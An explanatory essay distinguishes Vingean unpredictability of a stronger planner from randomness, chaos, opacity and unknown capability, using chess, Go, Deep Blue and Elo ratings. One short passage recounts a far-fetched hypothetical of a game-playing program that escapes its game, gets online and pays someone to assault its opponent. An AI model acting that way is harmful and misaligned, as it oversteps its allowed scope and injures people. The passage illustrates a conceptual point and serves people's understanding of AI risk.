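# Why a smarter planner's unpredictability is not randomness, chaos, opacity or ignorance of its abilities

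## What do people mean when they call an AI unpredictable?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is unpredictable when the people watching it cannot say in advance what it will do or what the outcome will be. This can have several causes. The system may plan better than its observers and find moves they would miss. It may behave randomly. Its behaviour may depend on differences too small for anyone to measure, or outsiders may be unable to see or follow how it works. People may also not yet know how good it is. Researchers and journalists use one word for all of these, although the causes have different remedies and support quite different forecasts.

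In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said of AI systems that reason, "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes." According to Reuters (2024), his example was the strongest chess programs, whose moves even the best human players cannot foresee. Reuters added the example of AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, whose 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised experts. In both cases, the program plans further ahead than the people watching. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, a philosophical preprint about the programs behind chatbots, associates unpredictability with randomness and noise, and presents it as a possible sign of lifelike autonomy. A Go program that chose its moves at random would be unpredictable in this sense, but it would lose.

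Some writers mix these senses. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) carefully defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions a system will take towards its objectives, even when they know its final goals. He separates this from the difficulty of explaining an AI's behaviour, and he allows that statistical guesses can still do better than chance. Yet the writers he quotes as having reached similar conclusions include one who blames programs that are becoming "more intelligent and less transparent", and another who blames complexity that causes errors. Greater intelligence, lack of transparency and error are separate complaints, and fixing one may not fix the others.

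### Probabilities, actions and outcomes

Predicting something means assigning a probability to each thing that might happen, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The more evenly a forecaster has to spread the probability, the less predictable the event is. For example, White has 20 legal first moves in chess. Someone who knows only the rules might give each move 5%, while someone who has watched strong players would put most of the probability on a handful.

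Entropy is the standard measure of this spread in information theory. For possibilities with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, measured in bits. Twenty equally likely moves give log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Two equally likely moves give 1 bit, and certainty gives zero.

A forecaster is calibrated if her 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels. This is easier to achieve than it sounds. Someone who assigns 5% to each of the 20 possible opening moves in chess is automatically calibrated, because exactly one of them occurs each time. Similarly, if a bent coin lands heads 99 times in 100, a forecaster who always gives heads and tails 50% each is perfectly calibrated, because one of her two predictions comes true on every toss, yet she has missed the coin's strong bias. Calibration shows that a forecaster's stated doubt matches her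 results, but not that a better-informed person would share that doubt.

People who call an AI unpredictable may mean that they don't know what it will do next (action uncertainty) or that they don't know how things will end (outcome uncertainty). If a man buys a lottery ticket every Friday, his friends know what he will do but are very uncertain about the result. A club player facing a chess champion, by contrast, can't name the champion's next move but is fairly sure who will win.

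An outcome in this sense is usually a broad class of endings. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out that the prediction that former world chess champion Garry Kasparov will win a game covers a vast number of possible final positions. A draw or a loss would still refute the prediction.

### Five sources of doubt

A chess grandmaster is a planner, a system that chooses actions by working out which will lead to the result it aims at. A weaker player cannot reliably predict the grandmaster's move because doing so would take the grandmaster's own analysis. Plus' *Practice Makes Perfect* explains that chess is a finite game with no random element in which both players have complete information, so in theory each could work out perfect play all the way to checkmate. The weaker player's uncertainty therefore comes entirely from the gap between the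 two players' thinking. Being unsure which actions a more capable planner will take, while being fairly sure that they will achieve its aim, is called Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

This kind of doubt arises only in a rich domain, meaning one too large or too open for people to know the best moves in advance. Noughts and crosses is not a rich domain, because an adult who has learned the game already knows a best reply to every move, and no opponent, however clever, can show her a better one.

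Randomness is variation that remains however well the predictor reasons, unless the predictor learns the result of the random draw. A die roll is an everyday example. Another hour of thought doesn't help someone betting on a fair die, but seeing how it landed does. The philosopher Antony Eagle remarks in *Randomness is Unpredictability* (2005) that coins and dice are random if anything is. He also recounts a thought experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher, in which a woman claims that she can taste whether the milk went into a cup before the tea. The experimenters hand her eight cups, four of each sort, in an order they have shuffled. The order is random to her but not to the experimenters, who know which cup comes next.

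Eagle himself goes further and treats randomness as a special case of unpredictability, a wide usage that makes room for chaotic systems as well as dice. The narrower definition keeps them apart, and next month's weather shows why that is useful. The atmosphere follows fixed physical laws. But two atmospheres that differed by less than any instrument could detect would, some weeks later, have different weather. This is chaos: behaviour that follows fixed rules but in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Scientists often model the weather with probabilities, as Eagle notes, and their doing so does not turn it into a die. Better thermometers and satellites improve a weather forecast, at least for the coming days, and they do nothing for a gambler. (A thrown die obeys mechanics too, of course. It counts as random for a gambler who has no measurements of the throw to reason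 from.)

A system can also be opaque, meaning that people lack access to, or understanding of, how it produces its behaviour. For example, someone who presses a button on a locked cabinet to light one of its lamps cannot see what determines which lamp comes on. Opening the cabinet may be enough to find out if it holds clockwork. But if it holds a neural network, a program whose workings consist of millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the owner can read every number and still not understand why a particular lamp came on. An opaque system can still be predictable. Few passengers could explain a lift's control system, but nearly all of them correctly predict where the lift will stop.

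Finally, suppose a stranger sits down to play at the chess club. Nobody there has seen her play, so she could be a beginner or a master. This is capability uncertainty, which means not knowing how good a system is at a task. The club's members are as unsure of her next move as they would be of a grandmaster's, but they are also unsure of the result. After watching a few games, they will have a good idea of how strong she is.

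### Ten forks in a path

A simple example lets us compare all five sources of unpredictability. A path forks ten times, and at each fork one branch leads on and the other is a dead end. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways of choosing left or right ten times, and only one reaches the far end of the path. An observer on a nearby hill can see the forks but cannot tell which branches are dead ends.

An observer watching a traveller set out can estimate the probability that the traveller will go left at each fork and the probability that the traveller will reach the far end of the route. The first estimate expresses action uncertainty, and the second expresses outcome uncertainty.

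The observer should write different things depending on who is walking. The first traveller knows the way and wants to reach the end. The second tosses a coin at every fork. The third follows a fixed rule so sensitive that a slightly different starting point would change the later turns. The fourth is a machine in a locked casing, and the fifth is a stranger who may or may not have learned the route. The observer may be equally unsure which way each of them will turn at the first fork.

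### What would remove each kind of doubt

| Source of doubt | What would remove it | What the observer can say about the final result |
|---|---|---|
| A smarter planner | Matching the planner's thinking | Probably the result the planner aims at, if the observer knows the aim and has good reason to trust the planner's ability |
| Randomness | Learning the random draw | The odds of each result, and the average over many draws |
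| Chaos | Measuring the start more exactly, which extends the forecast for a limited time | A close forecast at short range; further out, only the usual spread of results |
| Opacity | Looking inside and understanding what is there | Nothing on the strength of the opacity alone, though a long record of behaviour may support a firm forecast |
| Unknown capability | Testing | Anything from failure to success, until tests narrow the range |

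Removing the first kind of unpredictability involves a tradeoff between foreseeing a planner's exact moves and having it outperform us. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Programmers who set out to build a superhuman chess player therefore give up their ability to foresee its exact moves, at least without a machine's help. Learning how a die has landed involves no comparable tradeoff.

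### From Vinge's story to Yudkowsky's contrast

The idea began as a problem in writing fiction. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), Vinge recalls that in 1962, as a high school senior, he wanted to write about the first man whose mind was linked directly to a computer. His younger sister found the plot dull except for the part about a chimpanzee, so he wrote about the chimpanzee and saved the human hero for later. John W. Campbell, editor of *Analog* magazine, bought the story, "Bookworm, Run!". In its closing pages, a general objects to trying the device on a person, arguing that people cannot outthink something that is by definition smarter than they are.

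The important sequel never appeared. Vinge tried to write another story of that kind, but Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. More broadly, he wrote that when people create intelligences greater than their own, extrapolation breaks down and the world passes "beyond our understanding". His 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* describes science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge did not claim to be the only originator of these ideas, and credited earlier thinkers such as the statistician I. J. Good, who had already circulated them.

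Taken literally, the image of a wall means that nothing beyond it can be predicted, and not everybody accepted that. Yampolskiy quotes two replies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought people could predict the state the world was likely to settle into from the values of a superintelligence, a mind well beyond any human one. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought people could at least use the laws of physics to rule out some futures.

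In "Expected Creative Surprises", a post of 24 October 2008, Yudkowsky contrasted the "creative unpredictability of intelligence" with the "noisy unpredictability of a random number generator". A short summary that LessWrong readers reposted in *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises* describes a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". This claim is more modest than Vinge's and more useful, because the observer can still forecast outcomes. Unlike Vinge's, it requires the observer to know roughly what the planner wants and to have some reason to think the planner can get it.

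### Mixed cases, and the limits of "chance or ignorance"

Real systems usually fit more than one row of the table. For example, a new chess program might judge positions with a neural network and pick at random between moves it rates as equal. Its opponents would face both a strong planner and random choices, its engineers could not tell from the network why it chose a move, and nobody would know how strong it was until it had played some rated games. Any of these could be why a move surprises someone.

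Even a weak program could surprise people. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* considers an AI that does so because it searches differently from them, though it is less competent overall. Surprise is thus poor evidence of superior planning unless good results follow. The same entry points out that unpredictability can be limited in scope. A novice cannot imagine everything a powerful chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over.

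Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into chance, which they call aleatory, and ignorance, which they call epistemic. Uncertainty about the die is aleatory. Uncertainty about a grandmaster's next move is epistemic, but so is uncertainty about quite different things, such as the unmeasured details of the atmosphere, the inside of the locked cabinet and the strength of the stranger at the club.

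A weaker player who can't predict a grandmaster's move is missing no facts, only the computation needed to work it out. *Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper on how computer programs might represent beliefs, describes two chess-playing programs that agree they know the rules, conclude that they must therefore know whether White can force a win, and decide there is no reason to play. The rules do settle the question, but no foreseeable computer could search all the possible games to find the answer. Pointing to this lack of computation doesn't help much, though, because people are ignorant of the trillionth decimal digit of pi in the same way, unless they have a computer or look it up. The grandmaster's move differs from that digit because the grandmaster chooses it for where it leads, which gives the observer a reason to expect one ending over another.

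## How can you be unsure of a planner's moves and sure of the result?

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a distant city whose streets he doesn't know. At each junction he can't predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of the city and had to make different turns.

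The passenger's forecast covers the end of the drive but none of the steps that lead there. Most forecasts cover the steps too. To predict where the planets will be next year, an astronomer starts from where they are now and runs a model forward step by step, which also gives their positions on the dates in between. Some problems have a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and turns over every minute, you can tell that it will show heads after 100 minutes because 100 is even, without picturing each turn. But the same shortcut also works for any earlier minute, such as minute 37.

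Someone can be unsure of every turn a car will make and still be sure it will reach the airport. This is puzzling because the car gets there only by making turns, so being unsure of the turns seems to mean being unsure of the arrival. Yudkowsky's thought experiment about chess shows where this reasoning fails.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue. Before each of its moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. You might give 40% to a capture, 25% to castling, and divide the rest among two dozen other moves.

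Now a different machine, which does no chess analysis, replaces Deep Blue. On each turn it picks a move at random, using the probabilities you would have listed for Deep Blue in that position, so in the position above it castles 25% of the time. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* calls this machine RandomBlue. In the earlier version, from "Expected Creative Surprises", Yudkowsky listed probabilities for Kasparov's moves instead.

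RandomBlue draws its moves from your forecast of Deep Blue's moves, so your forecast of the next move is the same for both, but you would much rather play RandomBlue.

Some of the moves on the list are strong and some are weak. You can't always distinguish them, but Deep Blue usually can. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who designed it, describe a machine that combined a huge parallel search through possible continuations with a complex formula for judging the positions it reached. Deep Blue picks a move because it came out well in that search, whereas RandomBlue picks one at random.

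Small errors add up over a game. Suppose that in each position you assign a total probability of 2% to moves that look sound to you but lose the game. Deep Blue will nearly always avoid these moves. RandomBlue will play one about once in 50 turns, so its chance of playing at least one in a 40-move game is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

Yudkowsky's example of a dreadful move was to start the game by pushing the pawn in front of the king's knight two squares, which he thought Kasparov would never do. If he was certain of that, he should have given the move a probability of zero, and then the random machine would never play it either. But a forecaster can rule out only the bad moves she recognises. She has to leave some probability on the ones she can't recognise, and those are enough to ruin the random machine's game.

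### Solving the ten-fork example

The path with ten forks shows the same thing with numbers that are easy to check. With just one fork, suppose the observer thinks the left and right branches are equally likely to lead onward. A planner who knows the way takes the branch that does, while someone tossing a coin is equally likely to take either. The observer assigns these probabilities to each combination:

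| | Left branch leads on | Right branch leads on |
|---|---|---|
| Planner turns left | 50% | 0% |
| Planner turns right | 0% | 50% |
| Coin-tosser turns left | 25% | 25% |
| Coin-tosser turns right | 25% | 25% |

Adding across the rows shows that the observer expects the planner and the coin-tosser each to turn left 50% of the time, so you couldn't tell them apart from these totals alone. But the planner never takes the wrong branch, while the coin-tosser takes it half the time.

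For the whole path, imagine that each traveller writes down all ten turns before setting out, so that the list is complete even if the second turn would have led to a dead end. The observer thinks that each of the 1,024 routes is equally likely to be the open one. To find a traveller's chance of getting through, take each route in turn, multiply the probability that it is the open one by the probability that the traveller would choose it if it were, and add up the results:

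P(gets through) = Σ P(route *r* is open) × P(traveller takes *r*, given that *r* is open)

The observer gives both the perfect planner and the coin-tosser a probability of 1/1,024 of taking any particular route. For the perfect planner, the second probability is always 1, so the sum is 1,024 × 1/1,024 × 1, which is 1. For the coin-tosser, it is always 1/1,024, so the sum is 1,024 × 1/1,024 × 1/1,024, which is 1/1,024.

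Even an imperfect planner can get through. One who is right 95% of the time at each of ten forks, independently of the other forks, succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The observer still can't predict which way this planner will turn, because she doesn't know which branch is right.

| Traveller's accuracy at each fork | Observer's probability for any one route | Chance of getting through |
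|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,024 | 100% |
| 99% | 1 in 1,024 | 90% |
| 95% | 1 in 1,024 | 60% |
| 75% | 1 in 1,024 | 6% |
| 50% (coin) | 1 in 1,024 | 0.1% |

The observer is surest of the result at the two ends of the table. She knows that the perfect planner will get through, and she is 99.9% sure that the coin-tosser won't. She is much less sure about the good but fallible planner, who is right 95% of the time. Measured in bits, her uncertainty about the result is zero for the perfect planner, about 0.01 for the coin-tosser and 0.97 for the fallible planner, nearly as much as for a coin toss. Planning ability therefore makes an outcome predictable only when it is high enough for the task. On a path with 100 forks, a planner with 95% accuracy would get through less than 1% of the time.

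These figures also depend on whether mistakes can be corrected. A driver who misses a turn on the way to the airport can usually take the next one. If travellers could walk back out of a dead end and choose again, both the planner with 95% accuracy and the coin-tosser would always get through eventually. The planner would try about 10.5 branches on average, and the coin-tosser about 20. They would differ only in speed, which matters when there is a deadline.

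### Why your beliefs about the moves don't settle the result

A forecast of every move gives you a forecast of the game for RandomBlue, but not for Deep Blue. With enough computing power, you could follow every possible line of play, multiply the probabilities along each line and add up those that end in a win. If you did this with your lists for Deep Blue, you would get RandomBlue's chance of winning, which is far too low for Deep Blue. You also know that Deep Blue's choices depend on which moves are actually good, and the lists leave that out.

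According to Arbital, the forecasts for the two games can differ only because you lack "logical omniscience". Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* explains that probability theory usually assumes a reasoner has this perfect knowledge of logic, and so has already worked out everything that follows from her beliefs. No real reasoner has done this. A logically omniscient player who knew Deep Blue's program would know each of its moves in advance. She would give that move 100% on her list, so RandomBlue would always draw it and the two machines would play identical games.

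In principle, a person could do the same calculation. A reader of Arbital's entry on Vinge's Principle suggested running Deep Blue's computations by hand on paper, but conceded that it would take too long. *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, a radio piece (Foo, 2014), gives Deep Blue's speed as 200 million possible moves per second. A person checking one move per second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of the machine's search.

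Yampolskiy offers a short proof that no person can predict a superintelligence's decisions accurately. Anyone who could, he argues, could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which by definition is smarter than any person. The proof applies to predicting decisions in general, so people can still foresee particular ones. If a check leaves the world champion only one legal move, a beginner can predict it. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, a set of slides on comparing human moves with a computer's, has a related main principle, that agreeing with the computer on one clearly outstanding move means much less than agreeing on a choice among many nearly equal ones. Observers are mostly unsure of a planner's move when several moves look about equally good to them.

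Arbital's claim about logical omniscience fits chess, where the rules and the position are in full view. It doesn't fit the path example, because the observer on the hill has no map and can't work out which branches are dead ends, however long she thinks. Yudkowsky couldn't have worked out the way to the airport by reasoning harder in the passenger seat, either. These two observers can't predict the planner's choices because they lack facts, while the chess observer lacks computing power. In all three cases, the planner's choice depends on something the observer doesn't know, which isn't true of a random choice.

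The uncertainty therefore depends on the observer as much as on the planner. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) describes a chess model that gives every possible move a probability, using the values that strong chess programs assign to the moves and a profile of the player's skill. Here the predictor has better analysis than the human player it is predicting. People can also learn from a stronger planner. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, developed knowledge of the game that went beyond what humans had, and *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) cites work showing that people could learn some of it. A player who has learned an idea from a program should be less surprised the next time it appears.

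### From ratings to results

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels of skill apart. He can only guess the best move he can find, so he would make the same guess whichever of them was about to play. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore can't affect his guesses about moves, but it does affect his prediction of the result. The stronger he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on a win for Kasparov rather than a draw or a win for Mr. G.

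Chess players have a way of putting numbers on this. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the higher-rated player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, the power of ten is 10⁻², so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. This doesn't have to mean 99 wins in 100 games, since 98 wins and two draws would give the same score.

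The formula doesn't include any chess moves. Someone who had never seen a chessboard could look up the two ratings and forecast the result better than a keen amateur who had spent an hour studying the position after move ten. The forecast depends on the gap between the two ratings. Two superb planners with the same rating each have an expected score of 0.5, so an observer can be as unsure of the result as of the moves.

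The clerk does need both players' ratings to come from the same pool of players. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that one chess program that plays without searching ahead was rated 2895 against people on the website Lichess and 2299 in a tournament against other programs. Against an opponent rated 2100, the formula gives the program an expected score of 0.99 with the first rating and 0.76 with the second.

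### A real machine that plays from its predictions

Nobody has built RandomBlue, but some chess programs are similar. Maia is a neural network that learns to predict which move a human player will make, and it can play by making the moves it predicts. Each of its several versions was trained on roughly 10 million Lichess games between players of similar strength. Maia1900 learned from games between players rated 1900 to 1999.

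*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first guess of Maia1900, a chess program, matches the move of a player at the level it imitates 53.2% of the time, the best result until then. Yet Maia1900 plays hundreds of Elo points below those players. The researchers think it lacks planning, and tested this by letting it look ahead. Starting from Maia's predictions, the version with search tried out 50 continuations and shifted towards moves that led to better positions.

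Adding search improved the program's predictions of human moves slightly, to 54.3% at the best setting, but it improved the program's results much more. The program with search played 1,000 games at each setting against the program without it, and both drew their moves at random from their own probabilities. At some settings, the version with search won more than 90% of the games and was still the better predictor of human moves. So two players can look almost equally human to someone checking one move at a time, even when one beats the other in nine games out of ten.

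The comparison with RandomBlue isn't exact. Maia predicts people, whereas RandomBlue's forecaster was predicting a machine much better than herself, and part of Maia's weakness may come from the network's own mistakes. The weakest versions of Maia are also an exception. When set to strongly favour their most likely moves, they seem to play better than the people they imitate. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to averaging. Beginners make many different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often better than what a particular beginner would have played. RandomBlue doesn't get this benefit because it draws from the whole list of moves, including the unlikely ones.

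### What a surprising move should tell you

If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, you should become less optimistic about your game, but if RandomBlue makes the same move in the same position, you should expect to win sooner.

As Arbital explains, Deep Blue estimates its chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate, so your probability that it will make a certain move is your probability that it rates that move highest. When it makes a move that you gave 1%, you learn that it rated the move above every other, including your favourites. The move is probably better than you thought, because even if your favourites were worse than you thought, it still had to beat all the others.

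An invented example shows how much depends on the opponent. Suppose your opponent leaves a queen where you can take it. From the board, you think there is a 1% chance that this is the best move, because of a trap you can't see, and a 99% chance that it is a blunder. You then revise those odds given that your opponent chose the move.

| Opponent | Chance of playing it if it is best | Chance of playing it if it is a blunder | Your probability, after seeing it, that it is best |
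|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Strong planner, very rare slips | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Strong planner, occasional slips | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| RandomBlue | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. For the planner with very rare slips, the value is 0.01 × 0.9 divided by (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001). You learn nothing about the trap from RandomBlue's move, because it was equally likely to make that move with or without a trap. The middle two rows differ only in how often the planner slips, and that difference lowers the probability of a trap from 90% to about 50%.

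AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol is the best-known example of a surprising move that turned out to be good. The program had estimated that only one human player in 10,000 would have made it, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). That estimate was about people, and someone forecasting AlphaGo, which had already won the first game, had reason to give the move better odds. Hassabis (2026), the head of DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but that about 100 moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

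Deep Blue's strangest move in 1997 came from a bug, according to Murray Campbell, one of its engineers. Late in the first game against Kasparov, with its position already lost, the program made a move that ended its resistance at once. Campbell told Foo that it had been about to choose a move that would prolong the game, but the bug made it switch at the last second to what was in effect a random move. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a discussion on a chess forum, BB+ quotes the memoir *Behind Deep Blue*, which says that the machine moved its rook to the wrong square and that the team fixed the bug that night.

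Kasparov didn't know that a bug had caused the move. According to Boyd's *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, he spent the evening studying it and decided that Deep Blue was trying to tempt him into a long, losing sequence. This is the right sort of conclusion to draw about a strong planner that rarely makes mistakes, but in this case it was wrong.

The second game may have hurt Kasparov more. He set a trap of a kind that computers usually fell into, and Deep Blue avoided it with a very strong move. Later it made a mistake that would have let him draw, but he didn't see the chance and resigned. Campbell's theory is that Kasparov was overestimating the machine and assumed it couldn't have made such an error. Kasparov's aide, Mig Greengard, told Foo that Kasparov dismissed as ridiculous the idea that the first game's odd move had affected him. Greengard blamed the strong move in the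 second game instead, but he explained the resignation much as Campbell did, saying Kasparov gave the computer "the benefit of the doubt" that he would have refused a human opponent. Whatever first shook him, Kasparov seems to have underestimated how often Deep Blue made mistakes.

In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move led AlphaGo into a mistake. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was still about 70% at move 79 and collapsed only at move 87, as Hassabis explained in a tweet quoted in NPR's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016). AlphaGo resigned, but it had already won the match, so an observer who had trusted in its strength would have predicted the match correctly despite being wrong about that game.

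### Pinballs, thermostats and calibrated guesses

A result can be predictable when the individual moves aren't, even without a planner. An opponent who picks legal moves at random is as hard to predict from move to move as any opponent could be, but will almost certainly lose to a competent player. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* raised the same objection using pinball, asking, "Is gravity really such a genius?" The ball's path off the bumpers is very hard to calculate, but everyone knows that the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom.

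The objection is right that confidence about an ending doesn't show that a planner is at work. On the path with ten forks, the observer is almost as sure that the coin-tosser will fail as that the perfect planner will succeed. All but one of the 1,024 routes lead to failure, so she can derive the coin-tosser's failure from the odds at each fork, but those odds would never lead her to expect the planner's success.

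Other readers gave similar answers to the pinball objection. One noted that the odds of the ball going left or right at each bumper are enough to show that it will reach the bottom, but to show that Kasparov will win, you need to know that he is trying to win as well as the odds of each of his moves. Another imagined raising the hole or putting a barrier around it, which would make the ball come to rest somewhere else. If someone closes the road to the airport, though, the friend finds another way there. This suggests testing whether a planner is producing a result by changing the obstacles and seeing whether the result stays the same.

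A thermostat passes that test, up to a point. Another commenter on the post pointed out that someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will switch on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He thought none of Yudkowsky's examples were strange, because people act to achieve goals, and what they do depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee.

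This explains much of the airport drive, and it shows that an unpredictable route to a predictable end doesn't require much intelligence. But a thermostat follows a rule that anyone can learn in a minute. Its owner can't say when the heating will come on without knowing the weather, but given a record of the room's temperature, a child could say when it came on. Someone playing against Deep Blue can already see the entire board, and still can't predict its moves without the analysis behind them.

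The thought experiment might also seem to depend on a trivial kind of calibration. If Deep Blue had 20 legal moves and you gave each a 5% probability, you would be calibrated automatically. But RandomBlue would then be choosing uniformly among those moves, and its defeat would be unsurprising.

The argument doesn't depend on such an uninformative list. Suppose you learn to identify, in each position, a move that Deep Blue has a 50% chance of making, and you divide the other 50% evenly among the remaining 19 moves. If those are equally likely, this forecast is also calibrated, and it has about 3.1 bits of uncertainty instead of 4.3. RandomBlue improves too, and now makes the same move as Deep Blue in about 26% of positions instead of 5%. But it still plays your favoured move at random, while Deep Blue plays it only when its search rates that move best. Better forecasts narrow the gap between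 the machines, but it closes only when you can identify moves as good as Deep Blue's.

This may also explain a small disagreement about how well a machine like RandomBlue would do. Arbital predicts that you would beat it. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, an explainer from the website AISafety.info, describes an opponent who plays random moves that look reasonable to you, and says that the result would be truly uncertain. If the machine chooses from every legal move, you should win easily. If it chooses only from moves you might have played yourself, it is much closer to you in strength, and its advantage over a uniformly random player comes entirely from your judgement.

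### When the inference fails

*Belief in Intelligence* lists the beliefs behind the passenger's confidence that he will reach the airport: the friend driving him wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city well enough. If the friend secretly wanted him to miss the flight, the same skill and local knowledge would make him likely to miss it. If the friend had moved to the city yesterday, good intentions wouldn't be enough.

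An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can sometimes infer it. If the system's unpredictable actions have repeatedly led to the same kind of result, Arbital suggests, that result may be the goal, and similar results are likely in future. An observer who can't infer the goal may still recognise good design. In Arbital's example, people find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables were there to carry power efficiently and that the builder was highly intelligent, without knowing what the machine was for. They might then predict that the machine won't waste energy, but not whether it will make medicine or weapons. The observer also needs evidence of the system's skill, usually from past results in similar conditions. The less sure they are of that skill, the less sure they should be of the outcome.

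The domain also has to be rich enough for a better planner to find something new. In noughts and crosses, each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3⁹ (19,683) arrangements. An adult who knows the game may not know which corner her opponent will choose, but she knows the game will be a draw whichever it is. Hassabis puts the number of possible positions in Go at 10¹⁷⁰. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* notes that someone who had memorised every possible chess game could be sure that even the best program couldn't defeat her, but nobody can do this.

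A game is only this simple if the players are confined to it. Arbital gives a deliberately far-fetched example of a noughts-and-crosses program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. The program still couldn't force a win on the grid. But its opponent would be wrong to think she knew all its options, because the computer running the game is part of a much more complicated world.

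A system can surprise people in a rich domain merely by searching where they wouldn't look. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that chess players often say engines weakened by limiting how many moves ahead they search are easier to beat but don't feel more human. The researchers tested how well versions of Stockfish, then the computer chess champion, matched the moves of human players at different strength settings. With some irregularities, the stronger versions were the better match for players of almost every level, including players far weaker than the engine. Limiting the search made Stockfish worse at chess without making it play like a weaker person. Someone playing a weakened version might therefore find its moves as baffling as a champion's and still win.

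## How does this differ from randomness?

*Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises* describes the unpredictability of intelligence as "not at all like noise or randomness". A club player can find a grandmaster's next move as hard to guess as the next spin of a roulette wheel. A second grandmaster will foresee many of the moves, because she can do the same analysis, but she will predict the roulette wheel no better than the club player does.

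This suggests testing whether a predictor as capable as the agent would still be surprised. On the path with ten forks, a second traveller who knows the way can predict all ten of the planner's turns. But anyone predicting the coin-tosser's turns, whether a second coin-tosser with her own coin or the perfect planner, would get about half of them right and name the whole route one time in 1,024.

To count as equally capable, the second grandmaster must match the first in intelligence, see the same board, have as long to think and know that the first is trying to win. Even then, she may be surprised when two moves are equally good and the first grandmaster picks one out of habit or on a whim. An exact copy of a chess program with no random element, given the same position and the same number of steps, would correctly predict every move. Any surprise that remains once the predictor matches the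 agent in all these ways comes from randomness.

### Eagle on randomness

Eagle treats randomness as a special case of unpredictability and defines both relative to a predictor. The predictor combines what she can observe of a system's present state with the theory she accepts to get a probability for each later event. An event is unpredictable for her if that probability is below 100%. It is random if her observations don't change the probability given by the theory alone. Knowing the last ten tosses of a fair coin leaves the chance of heads at 50%, so the next toss is random. Tomorrow's weather isn't random, because one fine day makes another more likely. Far enough ahead, today's weather no longer affects a forecaster's probabilities, and Eagle is willing to call the weather random over that span.

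On this account, an event can be random for one predictor and not for another. Eagle imagines gods who can predict so much that perhaps nothing is random for them, and a fungus for which almost everything is random. The philosopher Timothy Williamson put an awkward case to him. Suppose you regularly play chess against someone who always beats you, and you can anticipate only his most obvious moves. Are his other moves random?

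Eagle argues that an opponent's moves can be unpredictable to you without being random, for three reasons. First, you believe that your opponent reasons and plans, so you won't accept any theory on which his moves have nothing to do with the position. Second, your opponent can predict his own play, and Eagle thinks that randomness depends on what a whole community, including its experts, can predict, rather than on what one person can. Third, you can study the game afterwards, work out the strategy and understand your opponent better next time, whereas studying a random event doesn't help anyone predict the next one.

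The appeal to the community is close to the equal-predictor test, with the opponent as the equal predictor. It is weaker when the planner is a machine that outplays everybody, because no human expert can predict its moves for the community, and it's doubtful whether the machine counts as a member. Eagle's other two reasons are stronger. Even a beginner's forecast changes with the position, so the moves aren't random by Eagle's definition. People can also often understand a move in hindsight, as they did with AlphaGo's 37th move, though a strong move wouldn't be random just because nobody ever understood it. The equal-predictor test avoids these difficulties by choosing a predictor as capable as the agent, which can be an imagined copy of the machine if no equal exists.

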